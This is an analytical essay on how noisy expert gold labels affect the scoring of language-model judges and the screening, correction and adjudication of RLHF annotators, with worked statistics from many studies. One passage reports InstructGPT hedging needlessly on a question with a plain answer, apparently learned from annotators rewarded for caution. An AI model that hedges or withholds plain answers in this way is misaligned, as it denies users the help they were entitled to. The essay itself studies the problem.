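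Experts can agree with one another and still be poor predictors of what recipients feel. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate supportive messages on questions such as how understood a message would make someone feel. The experts' agreement on these questions averaged 0.60 on weighted kappa, a chance-corrected coefficient that penalizes large differences in ratings more than small ones. People who had sought support had also rated how the messages made them feel. On six questions with such ratings, the experts' median agreement with the support seekers was 0.11, while crowdworkers reached 0.33.

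Kumar and colleagues caution that crowdworkers and support seekers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. The experts may also have been right about the quality of the messages. But if the label is a prediction of how recipients will feel, the experts' agreement with each other was a poor guide to its accuracy.

### Matching experts and reaching human level

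Researchers often say a model has reached human level when it agrees with experts as often as the experts agree with one another. This is correct under the right-answer model with independent errors, as long as both rates use the same kind of reference. A language model that matched individual researchers' labels 73% of the time would be right 84% of the time, as the researchers are. Its agreement rate would still be 11 points below the ceiling, because a model that was always right would match 84% of those labels.

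Comparing a model with experts is misleading when a study measures the experts against each other in pairs but measures the model against their combined answer. Combining answers cancels some of the experts' individual mistakes, which makes the reference easier to match. If each researcher is right 84% of the time, the majority answer of three is right 93% of the time. A fourth researcher with the same accuracy would match one colleague 73% of the time and the majority answer 79% of the time, a 6-point gain that comes entirely from the better reference.

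*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of comparison. Two clinically trained experts rated 60 responses that a language model had written to people in distress. They rated how far each response comforted the person (Soothe), offered another way of seeing the situation (Reframe), and agreed with the person's account of events and who was at fault (Endorse). Two other language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, also rated the responses, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the average of the experts' ratings.

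We can estimate how well a third expert would have done on the same test. If all experts use the scale in the same way and any two of them have a weighted kappa of κ, a third expert's expected kappa against the average of two is

4κ / (3 + κ)

The table applies this to each measure.

| Measure | Between the two experts | Third expert against their average (expected) | Qwen against their average | Claude against their average |
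|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

On Reframe, a third expert would probably have scored about 0.75, above Qwen's 0.71, although Qwen's score is slightly higher than the experts' 0.69. On Endorse, both models score well above even the estimate for a third expert, but the 95% interval for agreement between the experts runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If the true value were 0.64, we would expect a third expert to score 0.70, higher than either model. Chi and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the models outperformed the experts.

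The empathy study used a similar design. Over 21 questions, the median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median of 0.60 against the middle of the three experts' ratings. A fourth expert would probably have scored about 0.66 on that test, so Gemini was close to expert level but probably a little below it. On some questions, Gemini scored higher than a fourth expert would be expected to. When rating whether a supporter encouraged the other person to say more, pairs of experts scored between 0.62 and 0.73, which implies about 0.75 for a fourth expert, and Gemini scored 0.86. A few such results could occur by chance, since there were 21 questions and this one was based on only 50 conversations. Gemini also did much worse than the experts on some questions, including whether a supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, where it scored 0.17 and the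 experts scored 0.35 to 0.51.

### Leaving one person out

A fairer test holds out one human at a time and scores that person and the model against the same reference. In HREF, Lyu and colleagues compared each annotator with the most common answer among the other three, then compared automated judges with the same three-person answers. The humans matched 67.0% of the time. The best automated method matched 69.4% of the time and was ahead in 9 of 11 task categories.

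That 2.4-point lead somewhat overstates the automated method's advantage. The method combined several techniques, and for each category Lyu and colleagues picked the one that did best on the same comparisons they used to report the result. The best single technique, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that was also given a human-written answer, scored 67.9%. Without that answer, which the annotators did not see, the same model scored 66.2%.

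Even a clear lead on this test would not show that a judge has human skill. On general knowledge questions, picking the shorter response matched the three-person answer 61.6% of the time, while humans matched it 59.5% of the time. This rule can outscore humans there, even though it ignores the question, because the annotators tended to prefer short answers but often disagreed in individual cases. Across all categories, the same rule scored only 53.2%.

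The humans' 67.0% agreement also doesn't pin down the best possible score. If we ignore ties, which made up about 5% of the labels, the argument used for the divided-opinion model puts the best possible score on this test between 67% and 84%. It is 67% if all disagreement comes from toss-ups, and 84% if opinion is split to the same degree on every comparison. The automated method may therefore have been close to the best possible score or about 15 points below it. The four published labels per comparison could help to narrow this range.

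*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap between a model and crowdworkers. The crowdworkers rated how well AI assistants' responses supported users' control over their own decisions, with about five ratings per response. OpenAI's o3 had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58 with the average human score, while individual crowdworkers had only 0.32 with the average of the others. These two averages are nearly the same, so o3 was clearly better at predicting the average rating than a typical crowdworker was. The average rating may still be wrong, and Sturgeon and colleagues say they do not treat it as ground truth.

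Researchers have since turned this approach into formal statistical tests. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) removes each annotator in turn and compares how well the language model and that person represent the remaining annotators, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. It recommends the model if the model wins at least half of these comparisons. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends this to datasets where different people labeled different items. It replaces one label in each group of three with the model's and checks whether agreement within the group falls. Both tests measure whether a model can replace an annotator, which is a lower standard than whether its labels are correct.

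Xu and colleagues propose a much stricter test for claims that a model is better than humans. The model's agreement with the combined human labels must exceed √A, the upper limit on average human accuracy. With 73% agreement between researchers, the model would have to match their combined labels more than 85% of the time. If the combined label were a majority of three and all errors were independent, a model would need at least 91% accuracy to pass, compared with the researchers' 84%. They found that several models for classifying sentiment and for judging whether one sentence follows from another probably passed. But they assume that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. This may not hold for a model trained on human labels, because it may have learned the same mistakes.

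### A measured ceiling for rated arguments

Researchers can also measure the best possible score more directly, by revisiting their own ratings. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) did this for 52 of their 951 critiques of positions in areas such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Most of the questions at issue have no agreed answer, so the researchers rated the quality of each critique instead of deciding who was right. Cooper rated almost all 951, and her ratings are the main standard for scoring models.

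In one example, an argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The critique being scored is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three researchers gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Because the researchers' scores were so close, this gap is hard to attribute to noise in the standard.

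To measure the noise, at least four researchers independently rated each of the 52 critiques. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours in meetings, and were told to change a rating only because of a point about the critique itself. Cooper and colleagues treated the average of the final ratings as an approximation of the truth. A rater's score was a weighted average of their differences from the reference ratings on several scales from 0 to 1, so a lower score is better. A rater who gave exactly the final average would score 0.126±0.029 against Cooper's initial ratings. Cooper double-checked most of her ratings before the discussion, and the same rater would score 0.079±0.015 against the double-checked ratings.

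Double-checking therefore removed more than a third of the apparent error of a rater who had made no mistakes. A model that scored 0.126 against the initial ratings would appear to have no room for improvement, even if some of its remaining differences from Cooper were real mistakes. Cooper could consult the best language models' ratings while double-checking, which might have moved her ratings closer to theirs, but she felt that they added little to the benefit of looking again.

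OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model when Cooper and colleagues published their results in September 2025, scored 0.206±0.036 against the initial ratings. Three other researchers came closer. Oesterheld scored 0.139 against Cooper's initial ratings on the 209 critiques they had both rated, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. The other two scored 0.151 and 0.159 on the critiques they shared with her, compared with 0.211 and 0.204 for GPT-5. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were getting close to expert performance but had not reached the limit of the dataset. Models have improved a lot since then and may have closed much of the gap.

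These ceilings depend on how close the final average is to the truth. The average includes Cooper's own ratings, so she looks more accurate than she would against a fully independent standard. Discussion also cannot correct a mistake that all the participants share. Cooper and colleagues planned to double-check more ratings and add harder arguments to keep the ceiling above the best models' scores.

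## What a noisy standard does to the screening and training of annotators

Random mistakes in gold labels push annotators' scores closer together. The developer then rejects more good annotators, accepts more weak ones and needs a longer test to tell the two apart. Mistakes that researchers share are worse, because annotators who make the same mistakes score higher, and a longer test only selects those annotators more reliably. Screening can still remove people who guess or hardly read the responses, since they score badly against almost any gold labels.

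Developers often screen annotators by comparing their judgments with those of researchers or other experts. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists agreement with experts as one of two standard criteria for choosing annotators, along with agreement among annotators. To pass one of Meta's tests for *Llama 2* (2023), candidate annotators had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions that involved grading and ranking answers. In interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), four practitioners said they checked annotations against gold labels. Three said their data included truly ambiguous items, although they needed a single gold label for each. Developers have disclosed less about recent practice. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers align their models, found no further information on how OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-4 and later work.

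### A worked screening example

Suppose that gold labels are 84% accurate, as the right-answer model implies for a single researcher, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. An annotator matches a gold label when both are right or both are wrong. Someone who is right 90% of the time therefore has an expected score of

0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 77.2%

and someone who is right 80% of the time has an expected score of

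0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 70.4%

Errors in the gold labels have reduced a 10-point difference in accuracy to a 6.8-point difference in score. The scores also vary more by chance, because both are closer to 50%. Each annotator would have to answer about 330 items for the gap to reach two standard errors, compared with about 100 if the gold labels had no errors. If both annotators answer the same items, about 220 are enough, because some of the effect of the wrong labels cancels out.

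The table shows how often a 100-item test would misjudge these annotators.

| Gold labels | Pass mark | 90% accurate annotators who fail | 80% accurate annotators who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| 84% accurate | 75% | 26% | 19% |
| 84% accurate | 85% | 96% | under 1% |

With noisy labels and a pass mark of 75%, about a quarter of the better annotators fail and nearly a fifth of the weaker ones pass. A developer who kept the pass mark at 85% would reject almost everyone, and even an annotator who never made a mistake would fail slightly more than half the time.

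These figures are averages over many tests, but developers often give every candidate the same test. A test of 100 items contains 16 wrong gold labels on average, and 12 or 20 would not be unusual. With a pass mark of 75% and 12 wrong labels, 3% of the better annotators fail and 34% of the weaker ones pass. With 20 wrong labels, those figures become 56% and 5%.

OpenAI's 75% cutoff for InstructGPT was soft. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers also considered how well candidates flagged sensitive content, how well they wrote responses to sensitive prompts, and which topics or groups they felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively, so a good candidate could still be chosen despite a few wrong gold labels. Meta's pass mark was stricter, at 27 out of 31 (87%). If its labels had been 84% accurate and every question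 had offered two options, a flawless candidate would have passed only 43% of the time. However, Meta first collected answers from several team members, so its labels may well have been more accurate than one researcher's.

The example may also be too optimistic because it assumes that researchers are equally accurate on every comparison. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) simulates text labeling in which people are instead more likely to err on the same hard items. If everyone gets the easiest 40% of comparisons right and researchers get 66% of the rest right, researchers still agree with each other 73% of the time. Annotators who are right 90% and 80% of the time overall now have expected scores of about 76% and 73%. The gap is only 3 points because the annotators differ only on the hard comparisons, where the gold labels are least accurate. It takes about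 1,500 items per annotator for that gap to reach two standard errors.

### Checking annotators at work

Developers also compare annotators with experts after hiring them, to find out whether they are still paying attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, modeled an annotator who judges a share η of comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. If a careful annotator agrees with the expert at rate A, this annotator's agreement rate is

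(1 + (2A − 1)η) / 2

When A is 73%, an annotator who is always careful scores 73%, and one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons scores 68.4%. The expert would have to check more than 1,000 comparisons to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

Liu and colleagues also calculated the best any test could do, even if it knew what share of people would prefer each response. On three of four real datasets, such a test would still need 100 to 500 checked comparisons to reduce errors to a reasonable level, because many of the choices were close. The fourth had clearer preferences and needed far fewer. They point out that an annotator might label 1,000 comparisons a week, so the company would have to check hundreds per person. It could instead pay the experts to do all the labeling, but someone would have to assess the experts.

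One proposed alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice and check whether their answers match. The formula is the same, except that A becomes the rate at which a careful annotator repeats a choice. Repeated comparisons are therefore more informative than an expert's labels if careful annotators agree with themselves more often than with the expert.

That may not always hold. In a test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If careful annotators were no more consistent than this, checking them against an expert who agreed with them 73% of the time would be more informative. But the sample is small, some of the ten may have been careless, and people would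 probably repeat their choices more often within a single session, partly because they would remember them.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes also checking whether annotators change their answers when the wording or the order of the responses changes. It suggests giving inconsistent annotators' labels less weight in reward model training instead of discarding them. These checks require no gold labels, but they can't detect a consistent bad habit. An annotator who always picks the longer response would pass all of them.

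Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate attentiveness without gold labels or repeats. They show users responses from a stronger and a weaker model, expect attentive users to choose the stronger model's response more often than careless ones do, and then train on the attentive users' choices. But a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if that model gives the better response 60% of the time, or attentive only a fifth of the time and guessing otherwise, if that model's response is always better. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate how often the stronger model is better. This makes the experts' judgment the standard again, and an estimate of 60% from 40 labels has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. A careful user who preferred the weaker model's style would also look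 careless.

### Random and shared mistakes

If researchers' mistakes are random, the better annotator still has the higher expected score. A developer who knows how accurate the gold labels are can even calculate that an annotator who scores 77.2% is 90% accurate. Random mistakes therefore mostly add expense, because the developer has to pay for a longer test or for better gold labels, for instance from several judges.

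Mistakes that researchers share can reverse the ranking. Suppose that researchers always prefer the worse response in 10% of comparisons, perhaps because they like cautious wording even when a question has a plain answer, and are always right in the other 90%. One annotator does not share this habit and is right 90% of the time on every kind of comparison. This annotator scores

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

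Another annotator is equally good on ordinary comparisons but agrees with the researchers on 90% of the comparisons the researchers got wrong. This annotator scores 90%, although only 82% of their choices are right. A short test might pick the better annotator by luck, but a long one almost never would.

This doesn't show up in agreement rates. If the researchers trained the better annotator to share their preference for caution, agreement with the researchers would rise from 82% to 90% while the annotator's accuracy fell. From the rates alone, we can't tell how much of the rise in agreement at OpenAI between 2019 and 2020 came from better judgment and how much from copying the researchers' habits.

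Better scoring methods don't solve the problem if they still treat the experts as correct. For *SAM Audio* (2025), a project on separating sounds in recordings, researchers had experts score 40 samples and treated those scores as the truth. They estimated how often each candidate confused one rating with another, then selected those they expected to deviate least from the experts. This method accounts for incomplete tests and for chance in a small sample, but a candidate who heard a fault that the experts had missed would look less reliable. The researchers describe the 128 people they selected as representing diverse perspectives from the general public, but selecting for agreement with the experts probably made the group less diverse.

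InstructGPT may be a real example of researchers passing on a bad habit. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and listed several outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues note that the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about knowledge. The annotators may then have preferred responses that hedged, and the reward model may have learned the same preference. If so, the problem came from written instructions, but the annotators who followed those instructions best would also have scored highest against gold labels that favored hedging.

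Using the same people to evaluate the finished model won't reveal a shared mistake either. Ziegler and colleagues called this practice "perilous" in 2019, because it shows only that the model has learned to please those people. Stiennon and colleagues checked whether annotators' standards drifted during the project. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a model trained to imitate them, and the rate at which annotators preferred each stayed roughly constant. This check can detect a change in standards, but not a habit that annotators learned in their first week and kept.

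### Correcting annotators with wrong gold labels

Researchers also use gold labels to train annotators, as in the practice comparisons of the 2020 summarization project. If a researcher has mislabeled a comparison, an annotator who chose the right summary is told to choose differently next time.

Such corrections may be common. If gold labels are 84% accurate and mistakes are independent, an annotator who is right 90% of the time disagrees with the gold label on about 228 of every 1,000 comparisons. The researcher is wrong on 144 of these and the annotator on 84, so most corrections would be mistaken.

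| Annotator's accuracy | Corrections per 100 items | Corrections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43 | 22% |
| 80% | 30 | 43% |
| 90% | 23 | 63% |

Feedback from a researcher is thus most useful to beginners. Once annotators are as accurate as the researchers, half of the corrections are wrong, and that share rises as the annotators improve further. A developer could reasonably correct beginners but treat a disagreement with an experienced annotator as a reason to recheck the comparison.

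The effect of a mistaken correction depends on what the annotator learns from it. If a researcher clicked the wrong button or missed a line in the post, there is no pattern to learn, and the annotator may only become less confident. Such random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but an annotator who sees only a few dozen corrections may find an unintended rule in them. An explanation can help, since a researcher who has to give a reason may notice the mistake, and the annotator can check whether the reason fits the summary. Stiennon and colleagues also held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with annotators on video calls, so annotators had a chance to object.

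If the researchers all tend to favor cautious responses, each correction gives the annotator another reason to pick the cautious one. A sensible explanation ("this one admits uncertainty") makes the correction more convincing.

Toss-up comparisons cause a different problem. Suppose that 46% of comparisons are clear to everyone and 54% are toss-ups, a split that would also produce 73% agreement. A sensible annotator never misses a clear comparison and disagrees with the researcher on half of the toss-ups. The annotator therefore receives 27 corrections per 100 comparisons, all of them arbitrary, because another researcher might have corrected the opposite choice.

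If the researchers consistently resolve toss-ups in one direction, annotators can learn to do the same. Their labels then agree more but no longer show that the choice was close. When annotators split evenly between short and long summaries of equal merit, a reward model should give both the same score. If training leads 90% of them to pick the longer one, the reward model learns to score it 2.2 points higher, and the language model learns to write longer summaries.

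### When gold labels state what the developer wants

Some of these problems disappear if a gold label is meant to record what the developer wants. A company may prefer longer summaries even if readers are evenly divided. Correcting annotators who chose the shorter one then tells them about a decision they could not have guessed. A preference that all the researchers share is also no longer a mistake, because annotators are supposed to learn it. The 2020 project defined its task this way, so its annotators had good reason to adopt the researchers' taste.

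Random mistakes remain, however. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* treats the true label as the one a chosen labeling standard would assign. By analogy, the right answer here is the one the company would give after careful thought, and a tired researcher can still get that wrong. If two researchers disagree because they want different things, the company hasn't yet decided what it wants. An annotator corrected by both will get contradictory instructions and can't consistently satisfy either.

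Researchers can also dislike the results of their own instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward humility, yet they listed excessive hedging among InstructGPT's simple mistakes. The hedging may have come from annotators following that instruction.

### Evidence on filtering annotators and labels

Stiennon and colleagues tried removing the labels of the annotators who agreed least with researchers, and it did not improve the reward model. It should have helped if agreement with researchers identifies the best annotators. They also tried removing labels below each annotator's confidence threshold. The less confident labels improved the reward model's accuracy less than the confident ones did, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Stiennon and colleagues report that filtering the data generally hurt accuracy.

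The simplest explanation is that weak labels still contain information. An annotator who is right 80% of the time supplies four correct labels for every wrong one. Since most comparisons had only one label, removing an annotator also removed the posts and summaries they had compared from the training data. After the screening and dismissals, the remaining annotators may not have differed much. Some may also have had low agreement rates only because of mistakes in the researchers' labels.

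The finding is limited evidence against screening. Stiennon and colleagues give no figures for it, so a small benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. They filtered people who had already passed the screening, so the result is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had hired everyone. They also probably measured accuracy against labels from the same group of annotators, which would have counted the group's common habits as correct.

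*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) found that stricter filtering can help when a language model provides the labels. A small model, OPT-125M, labeled comparisons for training a model about ten times larger. The larger model averaged 70.0% on a measure called gold reward accuracy when trained on the 30% of labels that the small model was most confident about, compared with 66.7% when trained on all of them and 65.7% when trained on human labels. This is consistent with the 2020 result, because a model calculates its confidence in the same way for every comparison, while people differ in how they use a confidence scale. Also, the 2020 study measured the accuracy of a reward model, while the 2026 study measured the performance of a model after training.

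Developers can also judge labels one at a time without deciding who is a good annotator. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers used two reward models together to decide which existing labels to keep and which to reverse. When people checked the results, they agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. With a single older reward model, the rates were 69% and 57%. The 92% is far above the rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another, which suggests that the reversed labels were mostly mistakes on clear comparisons. Removing all of an annotator's labels would have discarded many good ones along with these mistakes.

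### The case for screening against imperfect gold labels

An annotator who guesses on every item is expected to score 50% no matter how many gold labels are wrong, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a 75% pass mark on a 100-item test. One who judges half the items with 90% accuracy and guesses on the rest is expected to score about 64% against the noisy labels, and passes about 1% of the time. Imperfect gold labels are therefore good enough to catch annotators who aren't doing the work, although they are a poor way to compare two conscientious ones.

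Screening tests with noisy gold labels also improve the group as a whole. Suppose half the applicants are right 90% of the time and half 80%, for an average of 85%. With the 75% pass mark, those who pass average 88.0%. Error-free gold labels and an 85% pass mark would raise this only to 88.8%. The developer gets most of the benefit but turns away a quarter of the better applicants. This matters a great deal to the people rejected, though little to a company with plenty of applicants.

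Careless work is common enough to justify some checking. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 main judgments because they were incomplete, came from people who failed attention checks, or showed other abnormal behavior.

The best recent experiment on this kind of screening is in Liu, Cai and colleagues' *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). They argue that test questions should have clear answers, because when people are split 50/50, a thoughtful choice looks the same as a random one. The questions should also look like the rest of the work, so that annotators can't save their effort for the test. The researchers found such questions by using a reward model to pick comparisons where people would almost certainly prefer one response.

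They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a platform for online studies, and asked each to pick the safer response in nine comparisons. Two of the nine decided whether the person got a bonus. For half the participants, these two were ordinary-looking comparisons that the reward model had picked. For the others, the same two comparisons included an obvious instruction to choose a particular response. In the first group, people who got both right were right on 92.2% of the other seven comparisons, while those who missed at least one were right on 81.1%. In the second group, the rates were 90.3% and 83.3%.

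Two clear questions were therefore enough to separate stronger from weaker work. The gap was 11 points with ordinary-looking questions and 7 with instructions, but with 45 people in each group, the difference between those gaps could easily be chance. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who pass such a test are better at judging close comparisons. Because the reward model was trained on human choices, it may also assign high confidence to a mistake that many people share.

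Clear comparisons also teach annotators little about what a developer wants, since nearly everyone already knows the answers. Close comparisons show how the researchers weigh accuracy against completeness, or caution against directness, and annotators can learn this by seeing many of the researchers' choices. Anthropic's crowdworkers had little such guidance, which may partly explain why they matched its researchers only about 63% of the time. A developer can use clear comparisons to decide whom to hire and close ones to explain its priorities, without penalizing anyone for disagreeing on the close ones.

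Screening may also distort the results less than feared. The InstructGPT models were trained on the choices of screened annotators, but when Ouyang and colleagues had unscreened annotators judge the models, they too strongly preferred them to the original GPT-3. The researchers also divided the screened annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the four training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Most of what they learned was therefore common to all the screened annotators. Because these annotators had all passed the same screening, what they shared could be sound judgment, a habit learned from the researchers, or both.

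## Settling disagreements by discussion or a further judge

When two researchers choose different responses, they can talk until they agree or ask someone else to decide. Both methods are called adjudication. Adjudication always produces a single gold label, but it improves the label only if the settled answer is right more often than the original answers were. A developer can test this with held-out researchers, who took no part in making the label. In the most detailed recent experiment, discussion raised agreement with held-out researchers only when the researchers who made the label felt strongly confident in it, and the sample was small.

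### Forms of adjudication

The method that takes the least work adds a third judge, who labels only the comparisons on which the first two disagree. Suppose each judge is independently right 84% of the time, as the right-answer model implies for OpenAI's researchers. The first two agree on 73% of comparisons, so the third labels the other 27%. The final labels are 93% accurate, the same as a majority vote of three, with an average of 2.27 judgments per comparison instead of 3. But the third judge never sees the 2.6% of comparisons on which the first two were both wrong, and if the disagreements come from toss-ups, the third vote is close to random.

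A senior researcher can play the same role. If that person is right 95% of the time, the final labels are 96% accurate. One person's rulings are likely to be more consistent than those of a changing panel, which makes them easier for annotators to learn. When a gold label is meant to record what the developer wants, perhaps only someone with authority can settle the question. On a question of fact, though, seniority helps only if the senior researcher judges more accurately, and every close comparison then depends on that person's habits.

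Unlike the previous two methods, discussion until consensus requires the researchers to explain their choices and keep talking until they all accept one answer. A researcher who would have lost a majority vote can still point out a false claim in one of the responses. Discussion takes more time, and the final label doesn't show whether the last person to disagree was persuaded or just gave up.

Researchers can also discuss a comparison and then revise their judgments separately, without having to agree. The Delphi method, an established way of collecting expert opinion, works roughly like this. Experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and receive information about the other answers between rounds, usually without meeting. *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many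 atomic bombs it would take to reduce American munitions output by a given amount. At first the largest estimate was 100 times the smallest, but by the end it was about twice as large. Nobody could check the true number, so the trial showed that the estimates converged but not that they became more accurate.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert makes a private estimate, sees the others' estimates, discusses them with the group and makes a second private estimate. A coordinator then combines the results. Any disagreement that remains after the discussion is visible in the second estimates.

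### Why independent labels come first

However disagreements are settled, researchers should record their own choices before hearing anyone else's. Suppose the second researcher hears the first one's choice and gives way in half the cases where they would have disagreed. Their agreement rises from 73% to 86.5%, and the right-answer formula would put their accuracy at 93%. Their true accuracy is still 84%, because the second researcher gives up right answers as often as wrong ones.

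Independent labels also show which comparisons need discussion and provide a baseline for measuring its effect. Cooper and colleagues could estimate the noise in Cooper's ratings of arguments only because she had recorded them before the group met. A developer who keeps only the adjudicated labels can't make such an estimate and loses the record of which comparisons were close.

### Agreement inside and outside the discussion

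Stiennon and colleagues found roughly 95% agreement on comparisons their researchers had discussed, against 73% on those labeled separately. But people who have just settled their differences will naturally agree, so we can't tell from the 95% whether a researcher outside the discussion would be more likely to choose the same response.

The table compares two extreme kinds of discussion. In the first, whenever two researchers disagree, one of them, chosen at random, gives way. In the second, they settle on the right answer whenever either of them had it. In both, each researcher is right 84% of the time before discussion, and the researchers' errors are independent.

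| | Agreement between the two researchers | Accuracy of the result | Agreement with a held-out researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 73% | 84% | 73% |
| One gives way at random | 100% | 84% | 73% |
| The right answer always wins | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Participants cannot tell the two discussions apart, so a developer has to compare the resulting labels with the held-out researcher's. Even a perfect label would match that researcher only 84% of the time, which makes the difference smaller than one might expect. A developer would need about 170 comparisons labeled each way to detect a rise from 73% to 82% at two standard errors.

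This test can't detect mistakes that the held-out researcher shares with the others, so a researcher from another team would provide a stronger one.

### Testing discussion on research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran an experiment of this kind while building a benchmark of how well language models judge AI safety research proposals. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. A language model wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 prompts, and four researchers judged the proposals for each prompt.

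The researchers first worked alone, with 90 minutes for every five prompts, or about six minutes per proposal. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each prompt. The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements on the five prompts, and then each researcher revised their scores separately. Between two proposals, a researcher counts as preferring the one they scored higher.

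Baig and colleagues tested each preference against the scores of the pair that had not taken part in the discussion. They compared preferences from before the discussion with the other pair's scores from before its own discussion, and preferences from after with scores from after. The table shows the results for proposals written for the same prompt, excluding ties, with the number of preferences in parentheses.

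| Preferences tested | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |
| Weak confidence | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium confidence | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong confidence | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| Strong confidence, scores at least 2 points apart | 46% (26) | 83% (18) |

The paper's main result is a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which compares all preferences before discussion with only the strong-confidence ones after it. Filtering for confidence alone raises agreement from 53% to 59%, and discussion accounts for the other 9 points. Those 9 points are only about one standard error, so they could easily be chance. Over all preferences, agreement fell by about 4 points after discussion, which is also about one standard error.

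Agreement rose most among strong-confidence preferences with a wide gap between the scores, from 46% to 83%. That rise is nearly three standard errors, and it is the paper's best evidence that discussion had an effect. But it rests on 26 preferences before discussion and 18 after, and Baig and colleagues examined several combinations of confidence and score gap. The uncertainty is also larger than these simple calculations suggest, because preferences about the same proposals are not independent.

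One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence preferences after discussion. That person agreed with held-out researchers on 59% of all preferences before discussion and 62% of the strong ones after it. The other six researchers supplied between two and eight strong preferences each, and about 75% of these 28 matched the held-out researchers' preferences. Agreement rose for all seven researchers, which is encouraging, but most of the individual figures mean very little because they are based on so few preferences. For example, one person's rise from 60% to 100% was based on seven preferences.

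### Better judgment or better-placed confidence

After discussion, agreement rose among strong-confidence preferences and fell among the rest. If discussion had generally improved the researchers' judgment, agreement over all preferences should have risen, especially since the held-out researchers had also discussed the proposals. We would expect the observed pattern if discussion mainly taught the researchers which of their preferences to trust. A researcher whose reasons held up under a colleague's questions could stay confident, while one who found a gap in their knowledge could report less confidence without changing the score. The share of preferences with strong confidence stayed at about a fifth, so discussion would have had to change which preferences were in that group without changing its size.

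The evidence somewhat favors this explanation, but the samples are too small to rule out the alternatives. Discussion may have improved some preferences and made others worse, or all the changes may be noise. One way to find out would be to take the preferences that ended up with strong confidence and check how often the same researchers' original scores matched the held-out researchers. If the original scores already matched about 68% of the time, discussion mainly improved the confidence reports. If they matched less often, the revised scores were better. This check is possible because each researcher recorded scores and confidence before and after the discussion.

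If discussion mainly improves confidence reports, a developer should drop the labels that are still uncertain afterward, because discussing them hasn't made them reliable.

Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging the two partners' original scores would give the same benefit as discussion. Agreement on the pre-discussion strong-confidence preferences went from 59% to 57% with averaging. They conclude that discussion added information missing from the individual scores. That is plausible, but the averaged figure comes from only 44 preferences and is also only about one standard error from 68%. Averaging may also have mixed a confident researcher's scores with those of a partner who knew less about the topic.

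Discussion also takes a lot of time. At the scheduled pace, the ten researchers spent about 54 hours judging alone and 36 hours discussing. In those 36 hours, they could have made between two and three more independent judgments of every proposal. The experiment doesn't show whether discussion or the extra judgments would have produced better labels.

### What discussion can and cannot settle

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. A language model, Fable 5, summarized the transcripts and assigned a main cause to each of 129 disagreements, so the share attributed to each cause is approximate.

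| Main cause | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems will behave | 23% | Evidence, often from new experiments |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A decision about priorities |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading it |
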